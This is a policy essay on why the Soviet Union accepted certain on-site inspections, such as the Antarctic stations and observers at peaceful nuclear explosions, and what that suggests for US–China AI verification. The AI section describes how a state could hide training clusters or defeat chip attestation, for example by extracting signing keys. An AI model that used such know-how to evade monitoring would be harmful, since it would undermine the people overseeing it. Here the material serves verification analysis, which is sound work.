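These are reasonable guesses about Soviet motives, but there is little direct evidence for them. Vasily Kuznetsov, who had led the Eastern delegation at the surprise attack conference, represented Moscow at the Antarctic conference and credited its success to "favourable conditions". Beck takes this to mean scientific cooperation during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, progress in the test ban talks and Khrushchev's visit to the United States.

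In January 1959 Moscow declined an American invitation to exchange observers with Antarctic expeditions, which it had tentatively approved. The news report *United States Proposal* gave no reason for the change. By May the Soviet ambassador in Washington was willing to go ahead with a treaty conference and wanted to settle differences with the Americans first, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959*. In December Moscow accepted much wider inspection of the same Antarctic stations. The secrecy of the stations had not changed since January, but Moscow was now getting a treaty in return for inspection.

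The Antarctic Treaty also fits Soviet doctrine. Kokeyev and Androsov write that in this period Moscow would accept on-site inspection only under general and complete disarmament. Nobody could keep weapons in Antarctica, so disarmament there was complete from the start, and Moscow could accept complete inspection without breaking its rule.

New Zealand, Australia and Britain carried out the first inspections in 1963, all at American stations in Antarctica. In January 1964 the United States sent two teams to inspect six countries' stations. The team that visited the Soviet stations consisted of John Guthrie, Jack Ruina, Victor Scheffer and an interpreter, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*. Ruina had recently directed the Pentagon agency that researched how to detect nuclear tests, and Scheffer was a biologist. The Press's *Antarctic Inspectors* (1964) reported that the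 team went to both Mirny and Vostok.

*New U.S. Observers For Antarctica* (The Press, 1966) reports that American officials later said inspectors had found no irregularities and expected none. Inspection was easy to accept partly because nobody thought there was much to find. Inspections continued even when relations were bad. Scully's *Inspection of non-U.S. stations in Antarctica* describes another U.S. inspection of foreign stations in January 1980, just after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

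The Americans also had secrets to protect in Antarctica. Under draft rules from the early 1960s, in the State Department's published records, American staff were to stop foreign observers from reading classified documents. Observers could examine them only enough "to ascertain that they are papers". Stations were to keep as few such documents as possible. An official called the rules one of the first examples of "inspection law".

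### Why peaceful explosions needed observers

Inspections in Antarctica took place far from any Soviet weapon. The treaty that Brezhnev and President Ford signed on 28 May 1976 was a larger concession, because it allowed American observers near a nuclear explosion inside the Soviet Union.

The Soviet government used nuclear explosives for engineering, since they could hollow out underground gas stores, seal runaway gas wells and perhaps dig canals. Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet Foreign Ministry negotiator, reports in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that there were 124 such explosions between 1965 and 1988. The United States carried out 27 and lost interest because the economic returns were small.

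In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. Nobody could tell a peaceful nuclear device from a military one, so a government could have tested a 400-kiloton warhead and claimed the explosion was meant to dig a canal. The 1976 treaty closed this loophole by applying the same limit to explosions outside the test sites.

Seismographs in other countries could estimate the size of a single explosion, but digging a canal might require a row of charges set off almost together, which looked like one tremor from a distance. If Moscow announced ten charges of 100 kilotons each, foreign instruments might confirm a total of about 1,000 kilotons, but they could not rule out one charge of 300 kilotons and nine of about 78 each, which would add up to the same total.

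Observers therefore got more rights as the planned total rose. The table is based on the treaty's protocol and the explanation in *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva*.

| Planned total yield | Could observers come? | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 kilotons | No | Nothing on site; the other side relied on its own instruments and on information from the host |
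| 100 to 150 kilotons | Only if both sides agreed | Check the rock and the stated purpose |
| 150 to 500 kilotons | Yes | Also measure each explosion in the group |
| 500 to 1,500 kilotons | Yes | Also install seismometers nearby to detect an undeclared extra charge |

No single explosion could exceed 150 kilotons, so every explosion in the last two rows was a group.

### Measuring an explosion without seeing the device

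The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol to the Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* describes in detail the procedure for measuring an explosion's yield. A cable ran up the same hole as the explosive. When the charge went off, a shock wave travelled up the hole and crushed the cable, and instruments on the surface recorded how quickly the crushed part grew. In the same rock, distances scale with the cube root of the yield. A charge twice as powerful would produce the same shock speed about 26 percent farther away, so the record of speed against distance gave the yield.

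For a 150-kiloton charge, the nearest part of the cable had to be about 16 metres from the canister holding the explosive. The observers also needed to know the type of rock, since a shock travels differently through granite and clay. They could examine core samples and watch workers drill part of the hole or take new samples.

Another rule limited the time between explosions in separate holes. If one 150-kiloton charge was 113 metres from a neighbouring charge's cable, the two charges had to go off within ten milliseconds of each other. The formula for this limit corresponds to a speed of six kilometres a second, about as fast as a shock crosses hard rock. The limit would keep one explosion from wrecking the neighbouring cable before that cable had recorded anything.

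Observers could bring their own measuring equipment, a local seismic network, geologists' tools and materials for field notes. For a group of ten charges totalling more than 500 kilotons, up to 20 observers could take part in the measurements, from 20 days before workers began placing the explosives until eight days after it was safe to return. In 1958 Moscow had offered to admit about the same number of foreigners to all six of its control posts combined. The observers would have had diplomatic immunity and access, along agreed routes, to places within ten kilometres of the explosions.

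For any explosion above 100 kilotons, the host also had to hand over a topographic plan of the sites where observers would work, at a scale of about 1:25,000. At the time, the maps that the Soviet government sold to its own citizens still showed rivers in the wrong places.

### How the host kept its secrets

The Soviet Union could still hide the most sensitive information. The observers could not look inside the canister, see papers on the explosive's design or approach its firing equipment. Soviet staff could accompany them everywhere. A Soviet employee had to take any photographs the observers wanted, using an instant camera that the Americans supplied, and each side kept a copy. Neither government could publish the measurements without the host's consent.

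The protocol also guarded against the possibility that the Americans would hide a listening device in their instruments. They had to send the Soviets a complete sample set, with design drawings, at least 150 days before workers began placing the explosives. Later they had to deliver two more sets in sealed containers. Soviet officials would choose one for the observers to use and could keep the other for up to 30 days after the explosion, long enough for engineers to take it apart. The engineers would therefore have an even chance of getting a bugged set if the Americans bugged only one of the two, and would be certain to get one if they bugged both.

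Each set had two recorders. After the explosion, a random draw decided which one the observers took home, and Soviet engineers could examine the other. The procedure protected the host from the inspectors. Like Louis Sohn's zonal inspection, it made a government that might cheat commit itself before it knew what the other side would examine.

### Why Moscow agreed, and how little it risked

The State Department telegram calls the treaty "a singular breakthrough" because the Soviet Union had never before agreed to on-site observation on its own territory. Timerbaev explains that Moscow agreed in exchange for being able to continue its peaceful explosions after the 1974 treaty. The Americans had already cut back theirs, so the negotiators were in effect discussing limits on Soviet explosions alone.

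The same Soviet officials had been much less flexible about weapons. In 1974 the Defence Ministry and the Ministry of Medium Machine-Building, which made the country's nuclear weapons, wanted each side to be allowed a few very large tests, including one or two above a megaton. The Soviet delegation dropped the idea partly because it saw that these tests would require "very complex and strict monitoring", which it would not accept. Igor Morokhov, a deputy minister of Medium Machine-Building, led the Soviet side in both this negotiation and the one on peaceful explosions.

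His ministry guarded the bomb designs but also wanted to use nuclear explosions for engineering. In the US State Department's *Telegram 16952 From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, the American embassy complained that the delegation was "heavily loaded" with people committed to such explosions, which it saw as an obstacle. But their commitment may have made observers easier to accept, because officials who would normally have opposed them now had something to lose by refusing.

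Moscow could also avoid observers by keeping its explosions small. Most Soviet peaceful explosions had low yields, and by Timerbaev's figures the largest reached about 140 kilotons. A canal experiment in the Perm region in 1971 used three charges of 15 kilotons. The Americans would have gained an automatic right to attend only if Moscow had gone ahead with much larger projects.

Ford said at the signing that American observers would witness "certain larger tests" on Soviet territory, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*. He sent the treaty to the Senate in July 1976, along with the one on weapons tests, but the Senate did not approve them. Both governments kept to the 150-kiloton limit anyway. Between 1976 and early 1985, Washington sent Moscow 13 inquiries about explosions that might have exceeded it, and Moscow sent eight.

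The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, after the two governments had negotiated stricter protocols. The last Soviet peaceful nuclear explosion was in 1988, so no American ever attended one under the treaty. The agreement is good evidence of what Soviet officials would sign, but not of how they would have treated 20 Americans staying beside a row of nuclear charges.

### Other agreements and offers

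The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 opened stations, equipment and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies to visits, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable notice. Nobody had a station on the Moon, so Moscow might never have to receive such a visit. The treaty did not allow anyone to inspect satellites in orbit or rockets on the launch pad.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required safeguards only in states without nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency would check that West Germany, for example, was not diverting nuclear material to bombs. Moscow had long wanted to prevent a West German bomb, and the treaty did not require it to open any Soviet reactors to inspection. In December 1967 the United States and Britain had offered to open many of their civilian plants, to answer complaints that safeguards would burden only other countries' industries,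 but Moscow did not follow them.

In December 1962 Khrushchev offered Kennedy two or three inspections a year on Soviet territory under a complete test ban. The following month the Soviet diplomat Nikolai Fedorenko called this an "important decision of principle", according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*. But Washington wanted more inspections, and the offer lapsed.

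When the United States and the Soviet Union, joined by Britain, resumed talks on a complete test ban in the late 1970s, they stopped arguing over the number of inspections. Under the terms they reported in 1980, a state that suspected a test could request an inspection, and the other state could refuse if it explained why. This was a large American concession, since Washington had once wanted inspections of suspicious tremors to be automatic. But refusing inspectors after an ambiguous tremor, and giving a poor reason, would have made the suspicion worse.

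Krass treats the report as a real compromise. The negotiators also agreed to settle further verification measures in principle before drafting the details, as Moscow had always preferred.

In June 1982 the Soviet government proposed terms for a ban on chemical weapons. Inspectors could visit the plants that destroyed existing stocks, perhaps under an agreed quota, and those that made small permitted quantities of the most poisonous chemicals. They could visit other sites only if the host state agreed. Early in 1984 Moscow accepted the permanent presence of inspectors where states destroyed their weapons.

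Two months later Vice President George Bush presented the American plan for short-notice inspection of all military and government-run facilities, which he said went "way beyond what we would have done a few years ago". The same rule would have opened a larger share of Soviet industry than of American industry, because the Soviet state owned nearly all of its industry, while most American chemical plants were private. Moscow could reasonably call this unfair, but it would have objected to foreigners in its military bases even if the Americans had opened every private plant.

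In June 1982, Gromyko told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would place some civilian reactors under international safeguards. Moscow would choose the reactors, and those making plutonium for weapons would stay closed to inspectors. The Soviet government signed an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency in February 1985, a few weeks before Gorbachev took office.

### What the accepted inspections had in common

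| Agreement or offer | Place inspected | Military secrets at risk | Who could refuse | What Moscow gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Research stations outside Soviet territory | Almost none | Nobody | Secure stations, and no Western bases |
| Test ban offer, 1962–63 | Sites of suspicious tremors | Whatever was nearby | The two sides never settled the procedure | A possible halt to American tests |
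| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Stations on the Moon | None at the time | The host could ask for notice | No American bases on the Moon |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Nuclear plants in other countries | None of its own | Moscow had no inspections to refuse | A check on West Germany |
| Peaceful explosions, 1976 | Engineering sites | Design of the explosive | Nobody above 150 kilotons; either side from 100 to 150 | Its engineering programme |
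| Test ban report, 1980 | Sites of suspicious tremors | Whatever was nearby | The host, with reasons | Progress toward a ban |
| Chemical weapons proposals, 1982–84 | Destruction sites and a few factories | Small at declared sites | The host, at undeclared sites | Progress toward a ban, and a better public image |
| Civilian reactors, 1982 | Reactors that Moscow selected | Very small | Moscow, by leaving a reactor off the list | An answer to complaints of unequal treatment |

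None of these arrangements gave inspectors a right to examine weapons the Soviet Union meant to keep. Inspectors at a chemical plant would have seen weapons due to be destroyed, and the 1976 protocol barred observers from looking inside the canister, even though the explosive it held was about to be detonated.

Moscow gave up the right to refuse inspections in Antarctica and of large group nuclear explosions. This suggests that the vetoes Tsarapkin demanded in 1959 had less to do with sovereignty than with what inspectors might find. But in both cases Moscow also decided how much there was to inspect, and it could avoid observers at explosions altogether by not firing a large group.

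The espionage argument explains why the weapons stayed closed to inspectors. It also fits Antarctica and the chemical weapons plants, where inspection matched the disarmament that states were carrying out. The reactor offer is harder to reconcile with the doctrine, because inspectors would have entered Soviet plants while the Soviet Union gave up nothing. In 1959, Moscow had called foreign supervision of its nuclear industry a sort of trusteeship. Soviet officials could evidently drop the rule tying inspection to disarmament when a place held no military secrets.

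The 1976 protocol provided for accurate maps, rock samples and visits by foreigners that lasted weeks. A government that was secretive on principle would have struggled to sign it, so it counts against the broad version of the secrecy explanation, although Soviet officials would have had months to prepare each site and could have managed what the visitors saw.

According to the gamesmanship thesis, Moscow might have accepted more inspectors if the West had offered terms it wanted Moscow to accept. The 1976 negotiations give this some support, since specialists from both sides took 18 months to work out how to measure an explosion without exposing the device. However, Moscow badly wanted to carry out the explosions, so the case doesn't show that equally careful drafting would have persuaded it to let inspectors into a missile base.

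If Moscow refused inspectors because it was weak, its refusals should have faded after about 1970, especially at missile and bomber bases, where parity should have made the most difference. Moscow kept inspectors out of those bases throughout the 1970s. The table does list four agreements or offers after 1970 that involved inspectors on Soviet territory, compared with only the test ban offer before then. But weakness had given Moscow little reason to close engineering sites and civilian reactors, which had never revealed how few missiles it had, so parity gave it little reason to open them.

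Better relations with the United States could explain the 1976 treaty, which both governments wanted as part of détente, but not the offers of June 1982. By then the Soviet army was in Afghanistan, Poland was under martial law and NATO was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe. Moscow made both offers around a special session of the UN General Assembly on disarmament, where it could hope to impress other governments, but it signed the reactor agreement after the session had ended.

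## Whether the same fears would recur in AI inspections

No agreement lets the United States or China inspect the other's AI programme. If one did, inspectors would probably spend most of their time in data centres, the buildings full of specialized chips where companies train and run AI models. Before 1985 the Soviet Union accepted inspectors only where they could work without examining weapons it meant to keep. Keeping inspectors away from secrets is harder in a data centre, because the chips they came to check may hold the model the host most wants to protect.

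The Soviet record shows which inspections Moscow refused and how it justified the refusals. It can only suggest how Washington or Beijing would react to foreign inspectors in a data centre, because it concerns a different technology and a different rivalry.

### What an inspector could take away

A trained model is a long list of numbers called weights. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without paying to train it. An inspector with access to the weights could therefore take a copy of the model itself, whereas an inspector at Plesetsk could have mapped the launch pads but not removed an R-7 missile.

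Inspectors can count chips without access to a model's weights, so a careful agreement could deny them that access. Training methods would be harder to protect, because an engineer who hears how a laboratory prepares its data can remember it after leaving.

| What an inspector might learn | How | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Copying files, or tampering with the machines that hold them | Run the model, or use it to train another |
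| Training methods | Reading logs and code, talking to staff | Skip months of its own experiments |
| Number and type of chips | Counting racks, checking serial numbers | Estimate how large a model the country could train, and how soon |
| Location and layout | Visiting, following the power and network cables | Plan sabotage or an air strike |

Mark Daley, writing for the defence website War on the Rocks in August 2026, adds that a monitor could learn how quickly a state can mobilize its computing power and which sites do national-security work.

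Equal access under Open Skies would have helped the stronger side more, but weights and methods stolen during AI inspections would be most useful to whoever was behind. A laboratory that trailed by a year might save much of that year, while the leader would learn little from its rival. The leader therefore has more reason to fear this kind of espionage, although knowing where sites are would still be most useful to the side better able to attack them.

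After his summit with Xi Jinping in September 2026, President Trump told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He was talking about sharing technology in general, and nobody had asked him to admit inspectors. He was reluctant to open up because he thought his country was ahead, whereas Khrushchev remembered refusing inspection because the Soviet Union was behind.

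### What inspectors would reveal about who is ahead

A government that was behind would reveal its shortages to inspectors. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. Inspectors could check this by counting the racks that held Chinese chips and seeing how often those chips broke down. They might also find American chips that Washington had banned from export, which would expose smuggling.

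An inspection could also embarrass the country that is ahead. Trump said the American lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", then added that some people said two. If an inspection showed a lead of six months, he would have a harder time arguing that the United States didn't need to share anything.

Chips are poorer evidence of strength than missile launchers. Two laboratories with the same number of chips can produce very different models if one has better methods. A government with few chips could claim that a secret method made up for the shortage, and inspectors could not disprove this by counting chips.

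Hiding weakness can backfire, as it did during the missile gap. Panda and James McKeon, who both work on nuclear weapons policy, make a similar point about AI in *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026). They argue that governments uncertain about a rival's capabilities find it hard to stop planning for the worst case.

### The questions about the H20 chip

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has already alleged that American AI hardware could be used for spying. The H20 was a slower chip that Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. Washington stopped the sales in April 2025 and indicated in July that it would allow them again. On 31 July the regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" that could let someone track the chips or shut them down remotely. It pointed out that American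 legislators wanted exported chips to report their location, which a bill introduced in the US Senate that May would have required.

Nvidia denied that the H20 had any such function, and the Chinese authorities published no technical evidence that it did. They discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip anyway, and by late August Nvidia had reportedly told suppliers to stop work on it. That same month, Reuters reported that American officials had hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. The trackers were separate from the chips, but they made the Chinese suspicion look less far-fetched.

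Beijing may have had motives other than fear. It wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security warning helped with that. Washington later licensed sales of a faster chip, the H200, and in November 2026 Bessent said Chinese orders had been few. He attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chips and did not mention tracking.

China could decline to buy the H20, so the episode is imperfect evidence of how it would treat inspectors. But many proposals for verifying an AI agreement depend on chips that report their location or activity. Chinese officials who objected to that function in chips their country had bought would be unlikely to welcome it in a treaty.

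### Monitoring before any limit

Daley describes an agreement that would test the old Soviet argument about the order of inspection and disarmament. The United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computing power, and let the other side monitor it. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that showed any tampering. A joint secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories and could ask for access to a site if something looked wrong.

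The agreement would not limit the size of a declared training run, so neither side would have to give anything up. In Soviet terms, inspections under such an agreement would be control over armaments without disarmament, which Khrushchev would have called espionage.

Daley thinks such a bargain could still be worthwhile, because advance warning would make surprises less damaging to both sides. He thinks this holds only if neither side expects a small lead to last. If a government believed that being first would give it a permanent advantage, it would have no reason to warn its rival. Daley doesn't claim to know which situation the two countries are in.

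Beijing would also object that if it accepted monitoring while US export controls stayed in place, American officials could measure how well the controls were working. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organizations rent in data centres abroad. Cui Fan, a Chinese economist quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thought that Washington wanted to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, though he wasn't discussing inspectors.

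### What the two governments had agreed by November 2026

At the September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a passage from each government's statement. The two passages are nearly identical, except that the American one uses Trump's term "super intelligence", and neither mentions inspection.

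The next steps were modest. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the same day that there had been talks "at a technical level" but that there was nothing to announce (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026).

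Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Inspectors in a data centre could not do so, because the same software can advise an officer or replace him, depending on how an army uses it.

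The dialogue was separate from the summit. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese business magazine, still described it as forthcoming on 24 November, and *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in Taiwan's United Daily News, gave the date as the 27th. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a social media account linked to Chinese state television, listed three likely subjects: defining serious risks, deciding which incidents to report and how quickly, and bringing AI into broader exchanges that gave other countries a voice. It also called for consequences for a government that failed to report an incident, but didn't explain how the other government would find out.

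Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thought an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to talk. That confidence also made Trump less willing to allow outside access, so he could approve a hotline and still refuse inspectors.

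### Declared sites and hidden ones

Inspectors who checked every declared data centre could still miss undeclared ones. The problem was the same in 1961, when inspectors watching a government destroy 300 missiles would have learned nothing about another 400 it had never declared. AI inspectors would have some advantages over missile inspectors, because a large group of chips working together, called a cluster, needs a great deal of electricity and cooling, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips.

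Suppose a government wants to hide 100,000 chips that use 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling. If they were all in one place, they would need 150 megawatts, and satellites could easily spot the substation and cooling plant. If the government spread them over 30 buildings, each building would need 5 megawatts, about as much as an ordinary commercial data centre. Splitting a training run this way would slow it down, but the government might accept that to avoid detection.

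To rule out hidden clusters, inspectors would have to enter thousands of ordinary data centres and check what the computers were doing. Many would be processing hospital records or bank payments, so even an inspection that found no violation could expose other people's confidential data. Searching a Soviet forest that held no missiles would not have carried that risk.

Inspectors could also start at the factories and follow the chips. But if they could account for a million chips only to within 5 percent, 50,000 might be missing. Moscow admitted in 1955 that inspectors would have the same trouble with nuclear material. Chips in other countries would add to the uncertainty, so Daley thinks a real agreement would need those countries to cooperate.

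### How better monitoring could make inspection less acceptable

Optimists about verification expect technology to let governments check more while intruding less. Daley accepts that satellites and automated analysis can do this, but he objects that the analysis used to find violations can also reveal secrets.

Even if a data centre reported only one figure a week, the share of its chips in use, an analyst might see after a year that use rose to nearly 100 percent for two months before each new model appeared, and could predict the next release from the next rise. A sudden drop halfway through one of these periods might show that a training run had failed. Daley suggests that a monitor could combine such reports with power consumption, satellite pictures, hiring and publications to work out a laboratory's schedule. The monitor could also store the data and analyse it again years later with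 better AI, so the inspected government can't know today how much it is revealing.

The government could protect itself by reporting less, for example only whether any run had passed the threshold. But its rival would then be less sure that the government was complying, and domestic opponents of the agreement could use that doubt to demand more access, which would expose more secrets. Daley's central claim is that solving one of these problems can make another worse.

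He opens with the 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year, and says both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The United States was secretly prepared to accept six, which supports his view. The claim about AI is a prediction, though, and there has been no AI agreement to test it on.

The history of satellites also provides a reply to Daley. Better analysis would reveal more from public evidence as well as from inspection data, so a government that kept inspectors out would still lose some of its secrets. American satellites photographed Soviet missile fields without permission for about a decade before Moscow agreed not to interfere with the satellites. If outsiders could already work out a laboratory's schedule from its electricity use, a weekly report would reveal little new. But this argument doesn't apply to training methods,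 which outsiders can't see.

### Checks designed to reveal little

Daley says that an agreement needs "filterability". The system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected government should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely only on a promise that inspectors will ignore what they shouldn't see. The 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions allowed a similar check by letting Soviet engineers take apart a duplicate of the observers' instruments. An AI chip can have 80 billion transistors or more, so engineers could not examine one nearly as thoroughly.

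In hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement about itself with a secret key its maker built in. The other side checks the signature and learns, for example, that the chip is running approved software, without seeing the data. Nvidia already sells chips that can do this, but attesting to the state of a machine falls far short of proving what 100,000 chips did over three months.

Companies designed these features mainly to protect customers from hackers and dishonest cloud providers. A state under inspection would own the building and could take the machines apart. In October 2025, university researchers extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000, and used them to get around the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. A national intelligence agency could presumably do more.

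Inspectors could also repeat part of the work. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist at Harvard, suggested that developers save snapshots of a model during training and commit to them in advance by publishing a short digital fingerprint of each. Inspectors could then choose a few segments at random and run them again on computers that both sides trusted. Louis Sohn's zonal inspection used the same logic. If a developer faked 40 of 1,000 segments and inspectors repeated 50, they would have about an 88 percent chance of repeating at least one fake. However, the trusted computers would have to hold the weights and data during the reruns, and the method would not detect a run the developer had never declared.

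A zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical procedure that convinces the other side a calculation was correct without revealing the inputs, would avoid showing anyone the weights. The obstacle is computing time. In 2024 cryptographers needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image-recognition network with 10 million weights. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released that year, has 405 billion weights and a training schedule of about 1.2 million steps. Proving those steps one after another at 15 minutes each would take about 34 years, even if each step took no longer to prove than on the smaller network. Computers can work on many proofs at once and the methods are improving, but in 2024 they were still far from handling a model of that size.

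In a 2025 paper from the RAND research institute, Mauricio Baker and colleagues proposed combining six largely independent forms of verification, including chip features, separate monitoring devices and channels for whistleblowers. They acknowledged that much of the technology had yet to be built or stress-tested. A year later, Daley still called it "conjecture" whether monitoring could filter out secrets when the opponent was a state.

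### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Analogies between nuclear and AI governance are popular. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear policy to think about AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that the analogy is conceptually flawed, chiefly because AI is a general-purpose technology. Panda and Chris LaRoche also criticized the analogy in a September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, though Panda thinks it offers useful guidance in some areas, including verification.

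Panda and McKeon complain that writers on AI confuse international safeguards on civilian nuclear programmes with arms control between rival states. Most of the Soviet refusals concerned arms control, so they are a poor guide to whether a government would let an international agency examine its commercial data centres. The Soviet Union itself agreed in 1982 to open some civilian reactors to such an agency.

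The Soviet state owned its missile factories, but private companies own most of the secrets in American data centres, so a leak could help a company's domestic competitors as well as China. Congress might also have to pass a law before foreign inspectors could enter. But companies might be easier to persuade than a defence ministry, because they already admit customers and auditors to some of their sites.

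The Soviet principle that inspection should match the disarmament actually carried out would be hard to apply to AI software. A missile was gone once inspectors had watched workers cut it up, but a company can delete a model in front of witnesses and keep a copy elsewhere, so nobody could confirm that it had given the model up. Negotiators could limit chips instead, because destroying a chip is permanent.

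AI also has no equivalent of a warhead for inspectors to count. The usual substitute is the amount of computing power used in training, which measures effort better than danger. A limit on computing power would lose its meaning faster than a limit on warheads did if training methods improved quickly. For example, if better methods halved the computing power needed for a given result every year, then after three years a legal training run of 100 units would achieve what had once taken 800.

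The Soviet fear that inspections would reveal the locations of hidden bases is less relevant to AI, because anyone can find the largest data centres in commercial satellite pictures. These pictures show the building and roughly how much power it uses, but not what the computers inside are doing, much as satellite pictures could not show the warheads on a missile during SALT I.

Daley adds a political difference. Some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and that each could destroy the other. Governments that expect the winner of an AI race to stay ahead for good have no comparable reason to hold back.

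Panda and McKeon think the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political and expect the same for AI. They still recommend preparing the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely, and propose an exchange between verification experts.
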